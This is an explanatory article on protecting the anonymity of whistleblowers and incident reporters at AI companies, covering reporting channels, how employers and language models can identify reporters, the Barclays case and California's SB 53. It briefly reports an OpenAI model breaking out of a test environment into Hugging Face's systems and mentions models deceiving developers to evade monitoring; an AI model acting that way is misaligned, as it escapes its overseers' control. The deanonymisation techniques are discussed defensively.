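# Keeping whistleblower and incident reports confidential from the AI company they concern

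## Who reports, to whom, and what the company could see

Confidential reporting about AI companies means disclosing a danger, failure or breach of rules at such a company to someone who can act on it, without the company learning who reported it. It draws on whistleblowing, in which an insider discloses wrongdoing, and on incident reporting, in which anyone who encounters a failure describes it so that others can prevent a repeat. Even if the recipient promises secrecy, the company may still be able to identify the reporter, because it often owns the laptop on which the report is written and the network that carries it, has a contract with the firm that receives it, and holds the access records that show who could have known.

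### The parties

The *operator* is the company that develops or runs the AI system in question. The *reporter* is the person who submits a concern or an incident, and the *submission* is everything that person sends through a channel, including text, files and later messages.

Reports can come from employees, contractors or outside researchers. Contractors work beside employees and may see just as much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) identifies whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors as a central question, because wider coverage may oblige companies to build more reporting channels. Outside researchers who test a system usually find a *flaw*, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines broadly as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects.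 An *incident* is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, although some databases also count near misses.

Human reports are still needed alongside automated monitoring. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that an operator may never detect harms spread thinly over many people unless those people report them.

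The *intake host* is the organisation that runs the servers where submissions arrive and are stored. *Key custody* means holding the keys that can decrypt those submissions, and the holder may be someone other than the host. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over the operator. In a US lawsuit, *discovery* is the stage when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other and from third parties. *Privilege* is a legal rule that lets someone withhold certain communications, such as those with a lawyer, from a court or an opponent.

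### Where a report can go

The nearest route is the company hotline, which may be a phone line, web form or mailbox that the company runs itself or buys from a vendor. Microsoft, for example, lets staff raise concerns about its frontier AI framework through its ordinary reporting channels, anonymously if they choose, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Two sources suggest that whistleblowers tend to report within their organisation first or early on, then go outside. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, noted in its *Call on AI Companies* that three-quarters of the people who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to resolve the matter internally. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of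 its 30 whistleblowers, who came from 15 industries, made their first report internally, and more than 80% had gone outside by their last report. Neither figure is specific to AI companies, and both leave out people whose reports came to nothing.

A report made outside the company may go to a regulator. Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has had a dedicated whistleblower tool for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, as Pingen explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). A report may also go to an independent organisation, such as a nonprofit or a technical evaluator, which has expertise but no power to compel anyone.

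An incident scheme collects accounts of failures mainly so that others can learn from them. The classic example is in aviation, where NASA runs a confidential safety reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration. California now has a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical AI safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

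Some people go to the press. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* covers six named cases that unfolded over years and sixteen anonymous ones that reached journalists in roughly one year, from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI believes that in the anonymous cases, internal channels did not exist for the concern, were inadequate, or were part of the complaint. It relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

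### Confidential and anonymous

A *confidential report* is one whose recipient knows who sent it and agrees not to tell anyone else. If an engineer sends a regulator a signed letter in confidence, for example, the official who receives it can phone her with questions and check that she works where she claims to. But her name is then on file, and a court order or a carelessly forwarded email could reveal it.

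An *anonymous report* is one whose recipient does not know who sent it. Another engineer uploads documents to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* without giving her name. Officials send follow-up questions to the tool's secure inbox, and she answers them there. The officials can't disclose her name because they don't know it, but they also have to weigh her account without knowing whether she witnessed what she describes. The Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, by contrast, requires identification and contact details, so a complaint made there can be confidential at best.

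"Confidential" and "anonymous" describe what the recipient knows about the sender. The company may well identify the sender of even a perfectly anonymous report from its contents. The useful measure is the *anonymity set*, the group of people who could have sent the report given everything the observer knows. Its size depends on the observer. To an official in Brussels, the sender might be any of several thousand staff, while a manager who remembers who argued with him in March may be able to narrow it to two people.

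### Five kinds of data

Every report creates information beyond its text. Different organisations hold different pieces, and a safeguard for one piece often does not protect the others.

| Data | What it includes | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The account itself, attached files, screenshots, dates | The intake host and whoever has the keys; the operator, if it runs the channel, and in any case it has the originals of its own documents |
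| Identity | Name, phone number, job title | The recipient of a confidential report; in an anonymous one, only the reporter |
| *Verification metadata* | Data from checking that the reporter is genuine: a work email address, a login record, a receipt | Whoever ran the check; the operator too, if the check goes through a company account |
| *Traffic metadata* | Who connected to the channel, when, from which device and address | The intake host and the internet provider; the operator, if the reporter used its network or device |
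| Handling trail | Case notes, requests for documents, interview invitations, emails among investigators | The recipient and everyone it consults, which often comes to include the operator's lawyers or managers |

A report's content can identify the reporter even without a name, through a turn of phrase or a detail that few people knew. For incident reports that will circulate widely, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends avoiding narrative text and using categories coarse enough that many reports fall into each. Such reports are better suited to statistics than to repairs, because a category doesn't give enough detail to fix a fault. An outside researcher who quotes the exact prompt that broke a model may also be identifiable. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers screen inputs and outputs in real time and periodically review their logs. Anyone with access to those logs could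 search for the prompt and might find the account that sent it.

Verification metadata exists because recipients want to confirm that a reporter is an insider. A hotline can do this by sending a confirmation link to the reporter's work address, but this leaves a record of the link on the company's mail server.

Anonymity tools only partly solve the problem of traffic metadata. Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and encrypted connections generally protect a message in transit. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), they do not work for people who may be on camera or whose computers may have hidden access built in, though they may still be viable for staff whom nobody watches closely. Monitoring software on a company laptop creates much the same problem. *Express* (2019) presents a messaging system that hides which journalist a message is for,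 but merely using such a system would mark the sender as somebody's source. The proposed remedy is cover traffic, which consists of dummy messages from ordinary people that look identical to real ones, so that the sender could be anyone who uses the system.

How investigators handle a report can reveal its contents to the company, even when the reporter has taken every precaution. This risk is easy to overlook because it arises only after the report is submitted. For example, if an investigator asks the company for one particular test log two days after a report arrives, the company can tell what the report is about and probably which team it came from, even if the submission was encrypted.

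### Why AI companies are a hard case

All of this would also apply to a bank, but AI companies differ in degree, first because so much is visible only to their staff. Bullock and Arnold argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. The gap between what staff and outsiders can see has probably widened since then. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Mills cites more than two dozen sources on debates inside the two companies over unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, including whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did that, outside researchers and users would be unable to test those models, and employees would be nearly the only witnesses. Leaders of both companies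 have voiced the general worry publicly, but a particular test result, or a decision to overrule it, may be known only to staff.

Few people know any given fact of that kind. Suppose a company employs 4,000 people, 40 of them can open the results of a dangerous-capability test, and seven attended the meeting where a manager decided to release the model anyway. A report that mentions the results has an anonymity set of 40 for anyone who can read the access list. A report that quotes the manager from that meeting has a set of seven, or six if it also includes a remark made after one of the seven had left.

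It can also be unclear whether a company's conduct is illegal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine safety test shows that its new model, with a little coaxing, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. They say a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but it is at best highly uncertain whether the company broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may break no law.

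Many whistleblower statutes protect mainly reports of lawbreaking, so people who report other dangers have to rely more on staying unidentified. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body.

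### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is the best-known statement of the problem. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published it on 4 June 2024, with endorsements from the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The month before, news had broken that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign sweeping nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

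Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names. Six of the eight who had left their companies signed openly, compared with one of the five still employed there.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments. The first was not to use contracts or vested pay to stop criticism about risks. The second was to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The third was to support open criticism, as long as trade secrets were protected. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who went public with confidential information after other processes had failed. In return, the signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

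The signatories did not define "verifiably". It could mean that the channel proves the sender is a real employee without learning which one, or that the employee can check the anonymity instead of taking the company's word for it. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by Saunders, one of the signatories, favours the second reading. It says the principles should allow people to raise concerns without having to trust the company to handle them alone. His example of a bad channel is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and can suppress anything embarrassing. In his example of a good one, the report goes anonymously and simultaneously to every director, to a regulator where relevant, and to a technically expert government body with no regulatory power. Sending it to all of them at once prevents any single recipient from suppressing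 it.

### What each side can fairly ask for

Reporters want to keep their jobs, their equity and their prospects in a small industry. They want the warning to reach someone who understands it and can act on it, and they want to hear what happened. They also want to speak without being accused of theft. They fear more than outright dismissal, and one insider told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Doubt that anyone would act on the report was also a common deterrent in Beri and Baker's cases.

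The operator's interests deserve equal consideration. It needs detail to fix the problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need the model, the version, the means of access and the location, while most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. The operator also owes fairness to any employee accused in a report, who should learn the substance of the charge and have a chance to answer it. It has trade secrets to protect, and Bullock and Arnold concede that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee give them to a competitor without punishment. It also has to keep its models secure, since a report that details an unpatched weakness could help an attacker. A reporting channel that works is in the company's own interest too, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls it a "useful pressure valve".

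Saunders offers a way to narrow the dispute over secrecy. He separates trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from the much larger body of merely confidential information, such as a record of executives dismissing a safety problem. The company has a strong claim to keep trade secrets from competitors, but a much weaker claim to keep merely confidential information from a regulator.

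In practice the two sides may not agree on what happened. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the reason he heard was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. Koch and two co-authors argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI is policing its safety staff rather than its own behaviour. Their article is advocacy, and OpenAI has given too few specifics for an outsider to test the claim.

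Most of an operator's fair requests can be met without the reporter's name. Engineers can repair a fault if they have the technical details and a way to ask the reporter questions, which an inbox like the AI Office's provides. Trade secrets are safe if the recipient is bound to protect them. Fairness to the accused is harder. Someone facing a serious charge may reasonably want to know whether the accuser could have seen what the report describes, or bears a grudge, and it is difficult to answer either question fully without identifying the accuser.

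## How reporters are identified, and what happens to them

An employer can often work out who sent a report by comparing its contents with company records, without access to the channel it was sent through. Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) notes that many organisations assume they will never find the source of a leak, even though workplaces now keep more records than ever. The company usually learns the substance of a report because a regulator has to put the allegation to it or a newspaper prints it. The designer of a reporting channel should assume that someone at the company will read the allegation closely and wonder who could have made it.

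### What the company can compare

Document access logs are the most direct way to identify a reporter. File systems commonly record who opened, downloaded or printed a document, and when. An investigator can list the facts in the report, find the files that contain them and check the logs to see who accessed those files. Staff who run a reporting channel cannot turn off the logs, but they can ask the reporter how widely each document circulated. They can then withhold figures that appear only in files that few people could access from anything they pass on.

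An AI company could automate this comparison with its own models, and OpenAI reportedly does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a story in The Information, the company's security team feeds news articles into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and email. The system then suggests which files contain the published facts and who had access to them. The story relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone, so the story does not establish what AI companies do. But the method needs little more than a search tool and records that most large employers hold, so a designer should plan for it whether or not AI companies already use it.

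Work devices and networks keep records that can identify a reporter. Monitoring software may capture a draft as the reporter types it, and network logs can show a visit to the reporting site. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) says that Microsoft's compliance software audits every exchange with its Copilot assistant and copies the text into a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. A reporter who asks Copilot to edit a complaint therefore gives the employer a copy of it. Illingworth adds that nobody has yet shown that an employer disciplined someone over the contents of such a log.

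Details in a report's text, such as a draft figure that somebody later corrected, can identify the reporter even when there are few logs. The most revealing detail is often that the reporter has made the same complaint before. Many reporters first complain inside the company, and a manager who received that complaint will probably recognise it when it comes back from a regulator. An intake form should ask early whether the reporter has already raised the matter, with whom and in what words.

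Timing further narrows the list of possible reporters. If a report arrives or an investigation starts two days after a meeting, the company may suspect someone who attended. Recipients can make the timing less revealing by holding a report for a while or handling several together, but a warning about a model due for release next week can't wait.

Some companies may also circulate marked copies, in which each reader gets a slightly different version of the same document, with a changed word or a rounded figure, for example. If the company later sees the passage verbatim, it can tell whose copy it came from. Removing a file's metadata does not remove a mark in the wording. The recipient of a report should therefore avoid showing the document to the company or quoting it exactly, and should give figures as ranges where the case allows.

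The employer can also ask people directly. Questioning works even if nobody confesses, because each believable denial rules someone out. If five people could have sent a report and four convincingly deny it, the fifth person's refusal to answer is close to a confession. Encryption doesn't protect against this. Protection has to come from a rule against asking that someone outside management can enforce, and from reporters not confiding in colleagues, who would then have to lie for them.

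### From 1,200 people to five

*Bits*, the unit used in information theory, measure how much each clue reveals. A one-bit clue halves the number of people who could be the reporter. Identifying one person among N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits, and a clue that cuts the anonymity set from N people to M supplies log₂(N/M) bits.

Suppose a company has 1,200 staff, and a report describes an evaluation result and a meeting about it.

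| What the company knows about the reporter | People who fit | Bits this clue supplies | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the company | 1,200 | – | 0 |
| Had access to the evaluation result | 60 | log₂(1,200/60) = 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Opened it that fortnight | 15 | log₂(60/15) = 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Attended the meeting described | 5 | log₂(15/5) = 1.6 | 7.9 |

Identifying one person among 1,200 takes 10.2 bits of information. The clues provide 7.9 bits, leaving 2.3, which corresponds to five possible people. The company needed only a permissions list, a log and a calendar invitation to narrow the group this far, and it got nothing from the reporting channel.

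Leaving out the meeting triples the number of people who could have written the report, from five to 15. But if the complaint is that a manager overruled the result at that meeting, a report that omits the meeting would leave out what the reporter needs to convey.

The calculation assumes that all five are equally likely to be the reporter, which is rarely true. If one of them objected during the meeting, the manager might think there is a 60% chance that she is the reporter and a 10% chance for each of the others, and the remaining uncertainty would fall from 2.3 bits to about 1.8. The manager could even be wrong that the reporter is one of the five, since someone who missed the meeting may have heard about it from a friend. Small anonymity sets also endanger the people in them who didn't report, because a company that freezes out all five punishes at least four people other than the reporter.

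### Matching the writing to a writer

The report's prose could supply the missing 2.3 bits. Language models have made authorship attribution, or identifying who wrote an unsigned text, much easier.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could identify who wrote a single text without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or their authorship, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One researcher, who had been a programme co-chair of the conference, ran this test alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did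 so for 49%, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

A company looking for a reporter has a staff list, which makes the task easier. On a sample of 2,000 of the reviews, giving Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%.

Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, but of none by people it rated as unknown. A researcher at an AI company who has published papers and argued on forums for years is in much the same position as the very familiar reviewers, while a contractor who has never published anything is fairly safe from this method.

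The employer, however, may have years of the contractor's emails and chat messages, which could make the contractor much easier to identify. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested an agent that tried to identify who wrote news articles. Its 20-name shortlist included the true author 78.1% of the time when it could search a database of earlier writing, compared with 1.2% without the database.

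Narrowing a shortlist to one person was harder. In a separate test without the database, the agent had ten samples of one suspect's writing and had to pick out that person's articles from a set in which half were by other people. It scored 0.645 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

People can be identified by what they write about as well as by their style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, relied mainly on content. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed names and other direct identifiers, and had an AI agent with web search try to identify them. It correctly identified 226, for $1 to $4 per profile, and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. In a larger test, they tried to match 987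 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 forum accounts. Their system found 45.1% of the matches with 99% of its answers correct, compared with 0.1% for an older method. People who link their accounts in public are presumably easier to find than people who are trying to hide, but an employer searches a much smaller pool. When the researchers accepted one wrong answer in ten, cutting the pool from 89,000 candidates to 1,000 raised the share found from 55% to 68%.

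A model can weaken a reporter's anonymity without identifying a single person. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract with five plausible authors, and checked whether the true author was among a small group of top suspects. In their example, a model assigns the five candidates 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The top two together pass a threshold of 50%, so they become the suspects. If a model could reliably narrow the five people from the meeting to two in this way, it would supply another 1.3 bits of identifying information.

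None of these experiments used a whistleblower's report or a company's internal messages, so the success rate in a real hunt for a reporter is unknown. A wrong answer might also be enough to start a hunt. On texts published after the models' training, when Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, 87% of its answers were right and the other 13% named the wrong person.

Paraphrasing a text can help hide who wrote it, but the effect varies. Desai and colleagues had another model paraphrase texts to disguise the author's style. For a set of peer reviews contributed by volunteers, this cut the accuracy of author identification from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, probably because the subject matter still pointed to the authors. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, so a form that asks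 for short factual answers is likely to expose less than one that invites an essay. The safest course is for the recipient to write its own summary and never pass on the reporter's sentences. If reporters use a chatbot to paraphrase, the company they are reporting may run it and keep its logs.

### The Barclays case

In 2016, Jes Staley, the chief executive of the British bank Barclays, tried to identify an anonymous writer using only his authority over the bank's security staff. He had started the job on 1 December 2015, according to the *Final Notice* (2018), the Financial Conduct Authority's penalty decision.

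On 21 June 2016, Barclays received an anonymous letter, purportedly from a shareholder, that made allegations about the bank's recruitment, some of them against Staley (MinterEllison, *First case brought by the FCA and PRA under the SM&CR*). It was one of two letters to board members about a friend whom Staley had brought in as a senior executive. Hamblin (2019) reports in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* that Staley directed the head of group security to find out who wrote them.

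The board opened an investigation into the allegations. According to the law firm Venable (2018), Staley apparently heard that using the security team to identify the reporter was inappropriate. He later asked whether the matter had been cleared, and then restarted the search.

Staley justified his actions on the grounds that the letter's author was not covered by the bank's whistleblowing policy, which at the time applied only to employees. When the FCA announced the penalties, it noted that rules requiring British banks to protect concerns raised by "any person" took effect on 7 September 2016. Barclays' internal investigation concluded that he had "honestly, but mistakenly believed" that his actions were lawful.

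In May 2018 the FCA fined him £321,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him another £321,230 (*Final Notice*, 2018). Both regulators reduced the fine by 30% because he settled early. Barclays separately cut his pay by £500,000. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

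Until the end of 2020, Barclays also had to tell both regulators each year about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The Bank of England described these measures as the first of their kind for a regulated firm. On 18 December 2018, New York's financial regulator fined the bank and its New York branch $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). Orrick's *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018) reports that the regulator found several senior managers had not followed or applied the whistleblowing policy, and that this allegedly allowed Staley's attempt.

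Barclays had a whistleblowing policy and, since 2015, a central whistleblowing unit, but the search for the anonymous author went ahead anyway. The policy protected only a category of people, so the chief executive could reason that this author fell outside it. A rule forbidding anyone to try to identify any anonymous writer would close that gap. The rule also has to bind the security team, which needs someone to go to if a senior executive orders a search. AI companies' security teams have good reason to look for people who steal model weights, and a chief executive could order the same team to identify a critic. Penalties imposed two years later do little for someone who has lost a job in the meantime.

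### How often reporters come to harm

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. They reconstructed each case from interviews and press coverage. Seventeen of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and up to three more may have, which gives a range of 57–67%. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. At least 13 people (43%) had worried about retaliation, and for another 12 there was too little evidence to tell.

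These numbers are not the odds facing an engineer at an AI company, because the sample contains only well-known cases in which the report got through. The retaliation figure could be too high because dramatic mistreatment attracts journalists, or too low because quiet demotions go unrecorded. The sample is also small. Even if it were a random draw from all whistleblowers, 17 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

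The cases are even weaker evidence on whether anonymity works, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought it. All four were anonymous at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner were later identified. The source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak of offshore financial records, stayed anonymous. Successes are probably undercounted, because a reporter who is never identified is less likely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

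Demand for anonymity seems to be much higher among ordinary employees. In *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, Keating (2026), of the law firm Littler, draws on benchmarking and survey data to report that anonymous reports to company hotlines have risen or stayed high in recent years, reversing an earlier move towards named ones. He attributes this largely to fear of retaliation, though that explanation is his own and doesn't come from the data.

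### Is it riskier to report internally?

Insiders are often told that over 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) attributes this figure to research by Kohn and colleagues on corporate cases under US federal whistleblower laws, and warns that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) gives a similar figure, 95%, for retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

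Neither figure measures the risk of reporting through a particular channel, because both are shares of cases. Most people report internally first, so most victims of retaliation would be internal reporters even if the choice of channel made no difference.

Comparing the risks also requires the share of all reporters who start internally. If that share is r, and internal reporters make up a share c of retaliation cases, their risk relative to other reporters' is c/(1 − c) divided by r/(1 − r).

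| Share of all reporters who start internally | Relative risk if they are 90% of cases | Relative risk if they are 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 times | 19 times |
| 75% | 3 times | 6.3 times |
| 90% | the same | 2.1 times |
| 95% | about half | the same |

So the well-known 90% figure could mean a ninefold risk or no extra risk. The 50% row matches Beri and Baker's sample, and the 75% row matches AIWI's figure for successful SEC cases. Both probably understate the true share, because neither includes employees who tell only their managers, and those employees can still become retaliation cases if they are fired. The true share may well be 90% or more, in which case the 90% figure is no evidence of added danger.

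There is still good reason to expect some difference, because an employer can't single out a person it can't identify, and a signed internal report shows who complained. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's legal department. That advice may be sound, but a share of cases is not enough to support it. A better study would follow people from the moment they first raise a concern and compare what happens to them by channel. AI companies could supply some of the data by publishing how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how many reporters suffer retaliation, all of which AIWI has urged them to track.

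## What the law requires a channel to keep secret

The main whistleblowing laws in the United States and the European Union do not plainly forbid a company to work out who reported it. Some require companies to accept anonymous reports, and some require whoever receives a report to keep the reporter's name secret. Nearly all forbid retaliation, but a reporter can use that protection only by coming forward. Under EU law, an employee who says her company demoted her over a report must first establish that she made it. If she reported anonymously, she has to give up whatever anonymity she has left and provide proof, such as a receipt, that the report was hers.

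### California's anonymous channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a *large* frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, has to run an anonymous internal channel. In late January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. Other developers have probably passed the threshold since.

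The channel is for *covered employees*, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, a theft of model weights that causes harm, and a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Who counts as a covered employee is unclear, and a court may have to decide. LawAI notes that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, since they all help prevent the theft of weights, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

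A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. That means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the company's model helping to make a mass-casualty weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

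The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. To update her without knowing who she is, the company needs an inbox like the AI Office's, and each time she checks it she creates new traffic metadata.

SB 53 requires the company to share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a complaint, but it also gives the report to the people with the most power to look for its author. The law does not specify whether they must see the reporter's own words or only a summary. A summary would be safer because it hides her writing style.

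Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, in FindLaw's copy, the duty to share a report with officers and directors does not apply to any whom the reporter accuses. Read literally, this exception removes an obligation but doesn't forbid a colleague to show the accused director the report. It also doesn't mention accused managers below the rank of officer. At Barclays, the chief executive whom the letter criticised ordered the search himself, so a company would do well to adopt a policy that forbids sharing reports with the officers or directors they accuse.

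### What SB 53 leaves open

SB 53 does not expressly prohibit the company from trying to identify the reporter. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify people who use the internal channel, especially if only covered employees can use it. If 60 of the 1,200 people in the earlier example are covered, a report sent through a restricted channel narrows the search to those 60 before anyone reads it, which amounts to 4.3 bits of identifying information. Opening the channel to all staff would remove that clue. Staff outside the covered group would have some legal protection, since section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, forbids retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of the law to someone with authority to investigate it.

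The duty to tell covered employees about their rights can also weaken anonymity. A company can meet this duty by displaying a notice at work and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by writing to each covered employee every year and making sure that all of them acknowledge the letter. The second method leaves the company with a list of everyone entitled to use the channel, so the first is better for anonymity.

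SB 53 requires the internal process to be "reasonable" and to allow anonymous reports, but it sets no confidentiality standard for the people who run it. If a reporter signs her report or includes details that identify her, no clause limits who may read it or how long the company may keep the connection logs. LawAI warns that a company could put the channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report.

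Reports to California's Attorney General have somewhat more protection than critics have suggested. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, found that SB 53 mentions the confidentiality of covered employees only once, in a rule about the Attorney General's annual report. LawAI likewise concludes that external channels have no confidentiality requirement. But SB 53 also lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Section 1102.7, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires the Attorney General, or the agency that takes over the call, to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential "during the initial review". The rule covers calls to the hotline, but it does not specify what happens once the initial review ends or whether a letter to the Attorney General's office gets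 the same treatment.

SB 53 allows the Attorney General to send covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the reporter's identity. The rule that Luskin found requires the annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, to be anonymised and not to compromise a covered employee's confidentiality.

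SB 53 also exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so a company cannot use that act to demand a copy. The Legislature justified the exemption on the grounds that publication might endanger public safety or the response to an incident, and did not mention danger to the person who made the report.

The law also leaves a gap in protection for honest mistakes. Using the internal channel requires only good faith, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the report reveals a danger or a violation. An engineer might misread an evaluation and sincerely report a danger that a careful colleague would have ruled out. She has used the channel as the law intends, but if the company identifies and fires her, she has no claim under section 1107.1, according to LawAI's reading. A company that wants people to use its channel should promise not to retaliate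 against anyone who reports in good faith, and make that promise enforceable by staff.

The definition excludes contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that he is really an employee. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators cut protection for evaluation organisations from the bill at the last minute, and that a nondisclosure agreement can still prevent an independent evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator. SB 53 does not protect relatives either, which LawAI considers a strong deterrent in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

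An employee who does have a claim gets fairly strong help in court. She has to show that her report contributed to how the company treated her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether it would discourage other employees. But LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, under the existing Labor Code, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of SB 53's transparency rules. There is no specific penalty for breaking a reporter's anonymity.

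A company could, however, choose to expose itself to the larger penalty. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to comply with its own. If the framework included a promise never to try to identify an anonymous reporter, breaking that promise would appear to count as a failure to comply. No court has tested this reading, but staff who want more than a promise in an internal handbook could reasonably ask for one in the framework.

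### The EU's duty of confidentiality

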